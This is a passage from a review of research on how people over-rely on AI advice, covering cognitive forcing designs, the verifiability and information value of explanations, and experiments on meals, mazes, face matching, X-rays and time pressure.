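In the attention model in *Beyond the Black Box*, the doctor starts thinking whenever thinking is worth the effort. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue instead that people usually form a general opinion of how good an AI system is and follow it or not on that basis, without examining each recommendation and its explanation.

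Buçinca and colleagues draw on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. The theory holds that people rarely think slowly because it takes more effort. *Worker-Centric AI for Decision Support*, a dissertation, develops the same idea and argues that a ready-made decision and explanation encourage fast thinking, since people can adopt both with little effort.

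On this view, the doctor doesn't start checking the paragraph unless the interface makes her. She has enough working memory to check it, so shortening it won't help much, and she doesn't work out for each patient whether checking is worth the effort. Features that make people check are called cognitive forcing, a term from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt clinicians who might otherwise settle on the first plausible diagnosis.

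### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but low in carbohydrate, choosing from about ten options each time. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognized and suggested replacements, with figures for carbohydrate and flavour. For a quarter of the meals, it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing one that contained little.

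Some participants saw the advice and explanation at once. Others used one of three forcing designs:

- Own answer first: they chose without help, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- Wait: a message said for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, and then the advice appeared.
- On request: the advice appeared only if they clicked a button.

The first three rows of the table cover the meals the AI got wrong, and all four rows concern only the choice of ingredient to remove.

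| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's mistake | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made a different mistake | – | 27% | 26% |
| Correct over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The best evidence for the engagement view is the fall in accuracy on meals where the AI was wrong, from 49% when people chose an ingredient alone to 8% when they got immediate advice. They could have seen the AI's mistake, because its list left out something on the plate, such as the rice. Comparing a short list with a photograph should not overload working memory. Cognitive forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

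Forcing did not improve overall accuracy. The averages imply that people did about five percentage points worse with forcing on the meals the AI got right, which cancelled most of the gain on the meals it got wrong. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale) but no more mentally demanding. Average trust and liking were slightly lower with forcing, though the differences could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues still conclude that people like the most effective designs least. They base this on the finding that people who trusted or liked a design less did better when the AI was wrong. But the causation could also run the other way, since someone who notices that the AI has missed a bowl of rice has good reason to trust it less.

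### An explanation without a recommendation

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) used learning as a test of engagement, since people who have thought about an explanation should learn something from it. Their participants judged which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. They answered three questions on each nutrition fact, one before any help, one with help and one afterwards.

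Depending on the condition, a simulated AI gave a recommendation with a one-sentence explanation, gave both only after the participant had answered, or gave only the explanation. For comparison, participants answered other questions without AI and then found out whether they were right, sometimes with the same kind of explanation. The table shows how much participants improved by the third question, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible improvement.

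| Form of AI help | People | After AI help | After right-or-wrong feedback | After feedback with a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Own answer first, then both | 268 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three kinds of AI help improved people's answers to the questions they received it on. But people learned measurably more than they did from feedback alone only when the AI gave an explanation without a recommendation, so they had to work out the answer themselves. A replication with new participants supported this result.

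The second row is difficult to explain with the overload view, because the sentences can't have been too hard to take in. Participants read similar sentences at the same point, just after answering, and learned from them when they came as feedback but not when they came with the AI's recommendation.

The result in that row is also a problem for cognitive forcing. One of the three designs in the meal experiment asked people for an answer first, and they showed no sign of having thought about the explanation. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that asking first may reduce overreliance by making people reflect on what they already know and stick to their own judgment. If so, it would also make them reject more good advice.

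The AI in these experiments was always right, so they can't show whether withholding its recommendation helps people catch errors. A doctor who sees only the area the AI has shaded on an image, and not its diagnosis, might still reach the same wrong diagnosis if the shading is in the wrong place. She might also be more confident in it because she worked it out herself.

### Later trials of forcing

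Later experiments have given mixed results. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly. In the first of three experiments, 80 people saw the AI's verdict automatically in half the session and on request in the other half. They requested it for 27% of pairs and followed it more often when they had asked for it. In the second, 77 people always saw the verdict and in half the session could also request a score for how similar the faces were. They requested the score for 12% of the pairs the AI got right and 20% of those it got wrong, and they followed the verdict less often after requesting the score.

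People apparently requested a verdict when they were undecided and a score when they already doubted the verdict. Their doubts had some basis, since they asked for a score more often when the AI was wrong. But neither design improved overall accuracy.

In the third experiment, 86 people first answered alone, then saw the AI's verdict only if it disagreed with them. The table compares their final decisions with those they made when the verdict appeared alongside the faces. The figures are shares of all decisions.

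| | Verdict with the faces | Verdict only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Went against a right verdict | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Accepted a wrong verdict they had seen | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Made the AI's mistake alone, so saw no verdict | – | 1.9% |
| Correct | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed or selective advice can reduce overreliance but also increases underreliance. This conclusion describes how people treated a verdict once they saw it. In the final decisions of the third experiment, however, selective advice led people to go against fewer correct verdicts, while the share of decisions that repeated the AI's mistakes rose from 2.1% to 2.8%. On the pairs the AI got wrong, people did significantly better when they saw its verdict from the start.

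People who answered first corrected 59% of their errors when the AI was right (RAIR) and kept 84% of their right answers when it was wrong (RSR). But in about a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong, they had already made the same mistake, so the disagreement meant to make them think did not occur. These comparisons are rough because the AI was wrong on only three of the 40 pairs in each block. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

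Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) found in *Not All Trust is the Same* that asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice increased overreliance. Their 300 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from an AI that was wrong in four of 15 cases. Explanations raised trust in the AI only when people had answered first. Many studies ask for a first answer, so their findings about explanations may not hold for a doctor who sees the advice straight away.

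The wording of a forcing question also matters. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some of the 214 participants had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase cognitive load, although participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful. Asking both seemed no better and possibly worse. In a small experiment on meals for people with diabetes, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, found no significant gain in accuracy from questions the AI asked to make people reflect.

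### Need for cognition

If people fail to check the AI's advice because they don't engage, those who enjoy thinking should do better. Buçinca and colleagues tested this by asking participants four questions from the need for cognition questionnaire and dividing them into high and low scorers. Again, the figures cover only the meals the AI got wrong.

| | High scorers, advice at once | High scorers, forcing | Low scorers, advice at once | Low scorers, forcing |
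|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Followed the AI's mistake | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Made a different mistake | 16% | 15% | 38% | 39% |

The researchers conclude that forcing mainly benefits high scorers and could widen the gap between high and low scorers. Only high scorers showed significant drops in overreliance and in errors on the complete task, which included choosing the replacement ingredient. But a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in the other don't show that the effect of forcing differed between them, and both groups improved by similar amounts at choosing the ingredient to remove.

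When nothing forced them to engage, people who scored high on enjoying thinking followed the AI's mistakes more often than low scorers, who made more mistakes of their own. Enjoying thinking evidently didn't make people examine the advice, which supports the claim that people don't engage by default. High scorers also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than immediate advice, while low scorers rated the two about the same.

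Gajos and Mamykina found a clearer difference. When people saw only an explanation, high scorers improved by 0.388 and low scorers by 0.255. But in Cau and Spano's *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), 288 people judged eight loan applications with various kinds of AI help or none, and the trait made no significant difference to their accuracy or cognitive load. Vasconcelos and colleagues also found no effect of the trait on overreliance in their hardest mazes.

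Cau and Spano suggest that differences between people with high and low need for cognition may shrink as tasks get more complex. Another possibility, based on two studies they review, is that the trait matters most when people have to choose to engage. In a 2019 study of music recommendations, explanations made low scorers more confident and high scorers less confident, but a 2020 follow-up found no effect of the trait. Listeners had to open the explanations themselves in the first study and always saw them in the second.

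Even the direction of the effect isn't settled. In another experiment, Cau and Spano (2025) found that explanations of individual predictions improved low scorers' reliance. Designers have little evidence for using the questionnaire to decide which doctors need forcing.

### Does forcing add motivation or change the costs?

Buçinca and colleagues want interfaces to increase people's motivation to think, but their forcing designs also reduce the extra time and effort that thinking takes. A doctor who has to wait 30 seconds with the X-ray on the screen can study it without losing any more time. If she has to answer before seeing the advice, she has already done much of the work of checking it by the time it appears.

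The earlier example with points shows how this could reduce overreliance without any change in motivation. At half a point per second, accepting all advice was worth 80 points per case and a 40-second check only 75, so the doctor accepted everything. Now suppose the aid makes her wait 30 seconds, and she studies the X-ray during the wait, so that she needs only ten more seconds to finish checking. Accepting now loses 15 points to the wait and is worth 65, while checking still takes 40 seconds in total and is worth 75, so she checks. Her overreliance falls from 100% to 25%, but by her own reckoning she is five points per case worse off than before, which would give her a reason to dislike the design.

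Partial explanations test the engagement view more directly because they leave out part of the reasoning, so the reader has to supply it. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested them with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

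Leaving a gap in the explanation for people to fill did not help more than giving them the full explanation, as it should have if lack of thought were the main obstacle. The result fits better with the view that people are put off by the effort of checking, because a full explanation leaves them less to check. It isn't decisive, since a partial explanation also contains less information. A fairer test would eventually show everyone the full explanation but make some people try to fill the gap first.

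De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, adds that people in the 2025 experiments engaged when they felt able to reason for themselves and otherwise relied on the AI, which De Jong considers consistent with the cost view. The maze studies are also evidence against the strongest form of the engagement view, because a highlighted path reduced overreliance without forcing people to engage.

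The meal experiment is harder to explain if people decide whether to check the AI by weighing the effort against the benefit. Comparing the AI's list with the photograph took little effort, and people still missed the AI's mistakes. The explanation would work only if people didn't realize how easy the check was or how often they needed it.

Two experiments could help to separate the explanations. One would compare a 30-second wait with the X-ray visible to an equally long wait with a blank screen. If forcing works because studying the X-ray during the wait takes no extra time, only the first should reduce overreliance, but if an interruption is enough to start people thinking, both should. The other experiment would put an ordinary case straight after several forced ones. Extra motivation might carry over to that case, but if forcing only changes how much time studying adds, the doctor would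 go back to accepting advice immediately.

### Forcing when time is short

Forcing people to engage takes time, which a hurried person lacks. If a doctor has 40 seconds per patient, a 30-second wait leaves her ten seconds for the advice, and the 100-word paragraph takes 25 seconds to read. Asking for her own answer first doesn't fit either, because in the example she needs 60 seconds to decide alone. A button that reveals the advice takes almost no time, but a doctor in a hurry can press it immediately, without thinking about the case first.

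Even without a fixed time limit, the delay from forcing matters more as time becomes more valuable. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. Suppose the aid can pick out 25 of every 100 cases, and those 25 contain 12 of its 20 errors. The doctor waits and checks in those cases, catches nine of the errors and accepts the rest of the advice. The table gives the value per case when a second of her time is worth half a point and when it is worth a full point.

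| | Half a point per second | One point per second |
|---|---|---|
| No forcing, accepts everything | 80 | 80 |
| Forcing in every case | 75 | 55 |
| Forcing in the 25 selected cases | 84 | 79 |

With forcing in every case, the unhurried doctor loses five points and the hurried one loses 25, although both make 95 right decisions in 100 instead of 80. Selective forcing is better than no forcing for the unhurried doctor and only slightly worse for the hurried one. But it requires an aid that can identify fairly well the cases where it is likely to be wrong, and the doctor will still accept the eight errors it doesn't select.

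A hospital might reasonably give accuracy more weight than it has in these points. De Jong doubts that many workplaces will, because they often judge staff on speed and can buy competing tools without the added delay. Nearly all the evidence comes from single sessions, and De Jong warns that people who see a forcing question every day may start answering it without thinking, much as they learn to dismiss repeated warnings. The doctor would then spend extra time on every patient without any benefit.

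## The view that explanations seldom contain what checking needs

Making a doctor study an explanation for 30 seconds helps only if the explanation contains something that would reveal a mistake in the AI's advice. According to the fourth view, explanations usually don't. If so, the problem is their content rather than the reader, and shortening them or forcing readers to pause will do little good.

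### Explanations that prove the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. They compare a good explanation to a certificate in computer science, which makes a solution quick to check even if it was slow to find. Colouring a network with three colours so that no neighbours match can take extremely long, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once. The highlighted path in the maze studies similarly lets people check the answer quickly.

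A small change to the question can remove this benefit. Suppose a maze has three exits and the aid must say which is closest to the start. If it draws a path to one exit, a person can see that the exit is reachable but not that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld predict that showing one path would not help, but that showing the shortest path to each of the three exits would. People would still have to trust that each path was the shortest.

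Highlighting part of a text can be enough to verify some AI answers but can mislead people about others. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader has nothing left to check. If it calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reviewer may still go on to call the film terrible. This may be why source passages and explanations had opposite effects on reliance in *To Believe or Not To Believe*.

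An explanation can also be bad when the advice is good. An aid that diagnoses lung cancer might highlight a mark outside the lung in a patient who does have cancer. A doctor who notices this has good reason to be suspicious, and could reject a correct diagnosis. If she avoids that mistake, she still has to work through the case from the beginning. For some questions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, no explanation can prove the answer, because it depends on events that haven't happened yet.

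As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They classify each explanation by whether it allowed people to verify the AI's answer, and note whether people with AI help outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. People with AI help did so in all five tasks with verifiable explanations, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, they also outperformed both when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

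The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public. The tasks also differed in other ways, since the five successes all involved mazes or questions with a definite answer, while many of the failures involved predicting things such as a person's income or future crimes.

### What an explanation can add

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use the value of information, which is how much better an ideal decision maker would do with a piece of information than without it. This decision maker knows how often each sign goes with each outcome and always draws the right conclusion.

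For such a person, they proved, an ordinary explanation is worth nothing. The aid computes its highlights from the X-ray and its own recommendation, so someone who has both and reasons perfectly could work out everything the highlights contain. If *R* is the best achievable average score, *X* the case, *Ŷ* the recommendation and *Z* the explanation, then

*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*).

Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, calls such explanations a "garbling" of the information in the case, meaning a processed version that can lose information but never add any. They can therefore help only people who would otherwise miss or misuse some of that information.

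People can both overlook evidence and use it carelessly. A doctor might miss a faint shadow on an X-ray until a highlight draws her eye to it. Or she might know what the signs mean but choose carelessly because she is rushed. An explanation could then help her judge whether to trust the recommendation. Someone who knows nothing about X-rays or the AI has no basis for judging a highlight and would need a direct statement, such as the probability that the advice is right.

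Suppose the aid recommends antibiotics for 100 patients who all have a shadow on the right lung. In 80 of them the shadow is pneumonia, and in 20 it is an old scar that looks the same. A doctor who accepts every recommendation is right 80 times. The table shows how well she could do with three kinds of extra information.

| Extra information | 80 right recommendations | 20 wrong recommendations | Right decisions |
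|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight, always on the shadow | Shadow in 80 | Shadow in 20 | 80 |
| Highlight, sometimes on a metal clip | Shadow in 80 | Shadow in 10, clip in 10 | 90 |
| Last year's X-ray | Clear lung in 80 | Same shadow in 20 | 100 |

The first highlight doesn't help her judge whether the patient has pneumonia. The chance is 80% both before and after she sees it, however long she looks, even though the highlight may accurately show what influenced the aid.

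The second highlight lets her reject ten bad recommendations, but only because the aid never marks a clip when its recommendation is right. If it also marked a clip in ten of the 80 cases it gets right, a marked clip would mean an even chance of pneumonia. She would make 80 right decisions in total whether she accepted or rejected the marked recommendations. Last year's X-ray is the most useful of the three, and it isn't an explanation of the recommendation. The aid could not have computed it from today's image, so it is new information even for an ideal decision maker.

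Guo and colleagues reject Fok and Weld's claim that an explanation must allow verification to be useful. General information about an aid's reliability can't verify any single answer, but it can help people make better use of what they know. The disagreement is partly about wording, since Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can help by exposing an obvious flaw in the AI's reasoning, as in the metal clip example.

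Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two older experiments. In the review experiments by Bansal and colleagues, most explanations added almost no useful information beyond what people's own answers already reflected, so the lack of improvement was predictable. In Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were poor judges on their own and had more to gain. The AI's highlights raised their accuracy by ten percentage points, but random highlights raised it by seven, so most of the gain may have had little to do with which words the AI highlighted.

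Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, tested an explanation that pointed out what people tend to miss. They asked 421 people to estimate house prices in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The researchers labelled two useful facts, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that people could make little use of them.

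The AI's estimate alone reduced people's average error by 5.96 percentage points. Showing how many dollars each feature had added or subtracted made no real difference (5.88). The reduction rose to 6.94 points when the display also highlighted the features that gave the AI information most people's guesses lacked. With a second AI, which was about as accurate but did not use the disguised facts, the same kind of display reduced error by only 5.31 points. The benefit therefore seems to have come from which features were highlighted rather than from highlighting alone. But it was only about one percentage point, and the researchers had created the gap in people's knowledge.

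### Easy and hard decisions

If people need knowledge to use an explanation, explanations should fail on the cases where people most need help. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues tested this in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (2024). Their 200 participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options, such as surgeon or professor. An AI's answer appeared above the text, and about half of the participants also saw the words that counted most for and against that answer.

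The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they worked without AI. Among the 14 biographies that the AI got wrong, the share of people who chose the same profession ranged from about 92% on the easiest to about 47% on the hardest. People accepted more of the AI's wrong answers as difficulty rose, and the increase was steeper with explanations (p = 0.039). On easy biographies, people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than those who didn't. On the hardest ones, this advantage disappeared and may have reversed.

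This evidence is suggestive at best. Zhang and colleagues divided the biographies into easy, medium and hard groups, and compared how much each form of AI help increased wrong answers relative to working alone. Explanations made no significant difference in any group. The matching pattern in accuracy was not significant either (p = 0.118).

In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) instead judged difficulty from each person's brain activity. They analysed data from 34 people who identified objects in noisy photographs. Participants had six seconds to choose one of four answers, then saw an AI's answer and had another six seconds to decide again. For half the session, a heatmap showed which part of the photograph had influenced the AI. The researchers used EEG recordings from the first decision to classify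 each person's workload on each photograph as low or high.

At low workload, people with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone. At high workload, they did worse than the AI alone, and their odds of resisting wrong advice were about a tenth of what they were at low workload. They were no better at accepting right advice, so they had not just started to agree with everything. The heatmaps had no significant effect at either workload, but with only 34 people, the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect in either direction.

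This result supports the overload view less than it first appears to, because the high workload came from the photographs, before any advice or explanation appeared. A photograph that takes more effort is usually also one the person can't identify, and either the effort or not knowing could lead them to accept the AI's answer. The measure of overreliance also included people who swapped one wrong answer for the AI's different wrong answer, which is more likely when they had little idea beforehand. Zhang and colleagues give a reason why more effort would not have helped: a heatmap often marks a sensible area even when the AI has misidentified what is there.

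### Two kinds of difficulty

In the maze studies, by contrast, a highlighted path clearly reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues point out that a large maze is hard in a different way from an ambiguous biography.

A large maze has one clear answer, but finding it takes a lot of effort. A maze 50 squares wide has 2,500 squares to search, compared with 100 in a small one. Checking a path still means following a single line. An ambiguous biography is hard because more than one profession fits, even though it may be no longer than a clear one. The highlighted words are likely to fit more than one profession too, which makes the explanation hard to check as well.

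What matters is therefore whether checking stays cheap as the task gets harder.

| Task | Finding the answer alone | Checking with the explanation | Likely effect on overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | Quick | Quick | Small |
| Large maze | Slow | Quick | Large reduction |
| Clear biography | Fairly quick | Quicker | Some reduction |
| Ambiguous biography or noisy photograph | Uncertain even with effort | Equally uncertain | Little or none |

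Clear biographies were easy to judge without help, so the reductions on them need a further explanation. People still accepted some of the AI's wrong answers on these biographies, probably because they read quickly after seeing its suggestion. Highlighting an unconvincing word could have been enough to make them look again.

A doctor checking an AI's advice can have trouble finding the evidence or interpreting it. If the AI warns that a patient is allergic to penicillin, finding the evidence in a 60-page record could take her ten minutes. A link to the right line lets her check in seconds, and saves more time in longer records. But if she is trying to tell whether a faint shadow is pneumonia or a scar, highlighting the shadow doesn't help, because she is already looking at it.

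The experiments that this account reconciles used different people, tasks and kinds of explanation, and any of those differences could also explain why their results differ. A direct test would vary both kinds of difficulty in one task, for example by making some mazes larger and blurring the walls in others so that people couldn't tell whether a gap was open. If the account is right, a highlighted path should help in a large, clear maze but not in a blurred one of any size.

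### Inspecting circuit boards and X-rays

Highlights can help professionals find errors when they have something to compare the highlights with. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments. In 2021, 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards for defects. In 2024, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw a score from an AI, and about half of each group also saw a heatmap. Balanced accuracy, in the first row, gives equal weight to images with and without a defect or lesion.

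| | Boards, score only | Boards, with heatmap | X-rays, score only | X-rays, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Seconds per image | 5.01 | 4.88 | 10.71 | 10.29 |

The factory workers improved in every respect without taking longer, and 73% of those with heatmaps beat the AI's balanced accuracy of 95.6%. This is strong evidence that explanations can help people who work quickly.

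The radiologists also became more accurate with heatmaps, but only because they followed correct advice more often. They overruled wrong advice slightly less often, which suggests general persuasion more than better checking. Judging by its accuracy figures, the AI was wrong on only about five images in each experiment, so the rates for wrong advice are rough.

The difference between the two groups fits Fok and Weld's argument. All the factory workers had a picture of a faultless board beside the one they were inspecting. The heatmap marked places where a board seemed to differ from a faultless one, so a worker could compare the two pictures there and see whether a part was missing. On the X-rays, the heatmap marked the areas that most influenced the AI's advice, and the radiologists had no picture of the same patient's healthy lungs.

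The heatmaps also helped people with no experience of the work. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with online workers, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the professionals. The reference picture may have supplied much of the knowledge the online workers lacked, but no group inspected boards without it, so its contribution is unknown.

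### Knowing when to leave a case to the AI

An explanation can also be useful because it teaches people something about themselves. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) asked 149 German estate agents to predict the asking prices of flats. For each flat, the agents chose, without seeing the AI's prediction, whether to predict the price themselves or delegate the task to the AI. Some had first studied charts showing how features such as living space and location generally affected the AI's predictions, but they saw no explanations for the flats they had to assess.

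Agents without the charts expected to be right 54% of the time but came within 10% of the price only 11% of the time. Those who had seen the charts expected to be right 44% of the time and were right 14% of the time, so their overconfidence was 29 percentage points, compared with 43 for agents without the charts. They also delegated 54% of the flats rather than 41%, and the average error across all predictions was about €184,000 rather than €335,000.

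The AI was much better than the agents, so anything that made them less confident would have improved the results. But the charts also seem to have helped them choose which flats to keep. Their average error on those flats was 39% lower than that of agents who hadn't seen the charts. They showed no such improvement on flats where they had to decide whether to delegate before seeing any details, which suggests they had not simply learned to predict prices better.

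A second experiment, in which 200 finance and insurance workers predicted whether borrowers would repay loans, supports this interpretation. Explanations lowered people's confidence by 6.5 percentage points on loans they usually judged badly and by 3.6 points on loans they usually judged well. Delegation rose from 53.5% to 59.1%, and correct predictions from 63.2% to 66%. The effects on confidence appeared mainly when people noticed that the AI's reasoning differed from their own.

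These explanations helped without verifying any answer, which supports Guo and colleagues against the strict form of Fok and Weld's claim. But the benefit is consistent with Fok and Weld's argument that it can be sensible to follow an aid that is more likely to be right than the person, even if it turns out to be wrong. Measures such as overreliance count this as a mistake. The estate agents got better at deciding whom to rely on, which doesn't require recognizing a wrong prediction.

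This kind of explanation also takes no time during the decision. A doctor could study the charts before her shift and learn that she tends to misjudge faint shadows in elderly patients. She would then know to give more weight to the aid's advice on those patients, but she would still have no way to tell when the aid was wrong about one of them. Similarly, the estate agents improved with the charts, but their average error was still higher than the €114,000 the AI would have averaged on its own.

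## Does time pressure increase overreliance, and do explanations change that?

The charts that helped the estate agents took up no time during the decision, but most explanations appear with the recommendation, when the reader may already be in a hurry. Time pressure might make people rely more on the advice, and an explanation might weaken that effect, strengthen it or leave it unchanged. Invented overreliance rates for the emergency doctor illustrate each possibility.

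| What the doctor sees | No deadline | Deadline | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Explanation that helps equally at any speed | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Explanation she stops using in a hurry | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| Explanation quick enough to use in a hurry | 30% | 35% | 5 points |

Each explanation lowers overreliance when she has time, but only the one that is quick to use limits how much the deadline increases it. The attention model in *Beyond the Black Box* can produce either of the last two rows, depending on how much effort reading takes. To tell the rows apart, researchers have to test people with and without a deadline, in each case with and without an explanation. Most experiments on AI advice lack at least one of these four groups.

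### Prescribing for aliens against the clock

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of the deadline in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, using a version of the alien puzzles that Lage and colleagues had used. Participants prescribed one of five medicines to a sick alien. The screen showed everything they needed to decide, including the alien's symptoms and a treatment plan of eight if-then rules.

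In one puzzle, the alien is thirsty, vomiting and bloated, and has a migraine and brain fog. Two medicines fit:

- Tranquilizers require a migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure. Low blood pressure is not among the alien's symptoms, but another rule derives it from brain fog.
- Vitamins require thirst, either vomiting or aching joints, and either broken bones or seizures. Another rule derives broken bones from brain fog.

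Tranquilizers are the best answer and score 1 because they use four of the alien's five symptoms. Vitamins use three and score 0.5, and the other three medicines score 0.

The AI's explanation named the symptom that a reader had to derive. In this puzzle, the AI recommended tranquilizers because of low blood pressure. A reader could check that with two rules instead of searching all eight.

But such a check shows that a medicine fits, not that it is the best one. If the AI had recommended vitamins because of broken bones, every step would have been correct, and the person would have found tranquilizers only by checking the other medicines. Fok and Weld's maze with three exits has the same problem.

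The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so its average score was 0.70. One group of participants saw the advice and explanation with the puzzle, and a second saw them only after giving their own answer. A third had no AI, and a fourth got a random mix of these arrangements.

Swaroop and colleagues created time pressure with two timers. One counted down the whole session. The other counted down a "recommended" 60 seconds for each alien, turning orange with ten seconds left and red at zero, then continuing into negative numbers. This second timer made participants feel hurried but did not cut them off, and they could ignore it without penalty.

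### When the hurry outlasts the timer

In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with the timers on in every other one. When the advice came first, overreliance was 0.51 without the timers and 0.56 with them, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.13).

The design may have hidden a larger effect. People who started without timers kept working at a faster pace after a timed shift, even when the timers were gone, so many of the "untimed" answers came from people who were still hurrying. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that participants learned a quick way to do the task and kept using it, even if it made them less accurate. A doctor might also keep hurrying in a quiet hour after a busy one.

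In the second experiment, 316 new people each did a single 20-minute session, either with timers throughout or with none. Each table cell shows the figure without timers, then the figure with them.

| | Accuracy | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 0.41 → 0.59 |
| Own answer first | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 0.36 → 0.44 |
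| Random mixture | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 0.50 → 0.44 |

When the advice came first, the timers raised overreliance by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008), which is good evidence that time pressure can make people accept more bad advice. In the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions*, people also gave AI advice more weight under a time limit. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier work by Rastogi and colleagues, who found that people with more time kept less closely to an AI's recommendation.

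Yet when the advice came first, the timers reduced accuracy by only 0.03, compared with 0.15 for people without AI. The AI improved accuracy by 0.11 without the timers and by 0.23 with them, so it seems to have helped people more when they were in a hurry. The size of that difference is uncertain, because only about 20 people worked without AI in each condition. In the first experiment, the timers did not reduce unaided accuracy (0.58 without them and 0.59 with them), but this may be because people kept hurrying when there was no timer.

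### Whether the extra reliance was a mistake

Swaroop and colleagues counted an answer as overreliance whenever a person repeated advice that was wrong or second-best. Half of the AI's imperfect recommendations were second-best, like the vitamins. The measure therefore includes more than accepting wrong recommendations, and part of the rise could come from people who checked the advice, found it suitable and moved on.

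The accuracy scores are compatible with this explanation. About 40 of every 100 recommendations were imperfect, so an 18-point rise means that hurried people repeated about seven more of them. If they chose the second-best medicine instead of the best each time, they lost half a point per choice, which would lower accuracy by 0.036, close to the actual fall of 0.03. If they chose a wrong medicine instead of the best each time, accuracy would fall by 0.07. But the hurried group may also have followed more of the good advice, offsetting some worse mistakes, so the averages can't confirm that explanation.

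In cost-benefit terms, relying more on the AI was also a reasonable response to the timers, which lowered people's own chance of being right but not the AI's. People working alone under time pressure scored 0.51 and the AI scored 0.70, so those who couldn't check the advice did better to accept it.

Accepting advice also left time for more patients. At the average speeds in the table, a hurried person who saw the advice first would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and score about 22 points. The same person would score about 17 points when answering before seeing the advice and 14 with no AI. An unhurried person who saw the advice first would score only 12. Whether a real clinic should prefer the faster method depends on how much harm a wrong prescription does compared with a longer wait, which the alien scores don't measure.

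### Answering first under pressure

Time pressure increased overreliance less when people had to answer before seeing the AI's advice. The rise was eight points, which Swaroop and colleagues describe as marginal. Under time pressure, people who answered first overrelied less than those who saw the advice first (p = 0.04), but they took 14 seconds longer per alien and were not significantly more accurate. Without timers, the two arrangements did not differ significantly in speed, accuracy or overreliance, so an experiment without time pressure would have given designers no reason to prefer either one.

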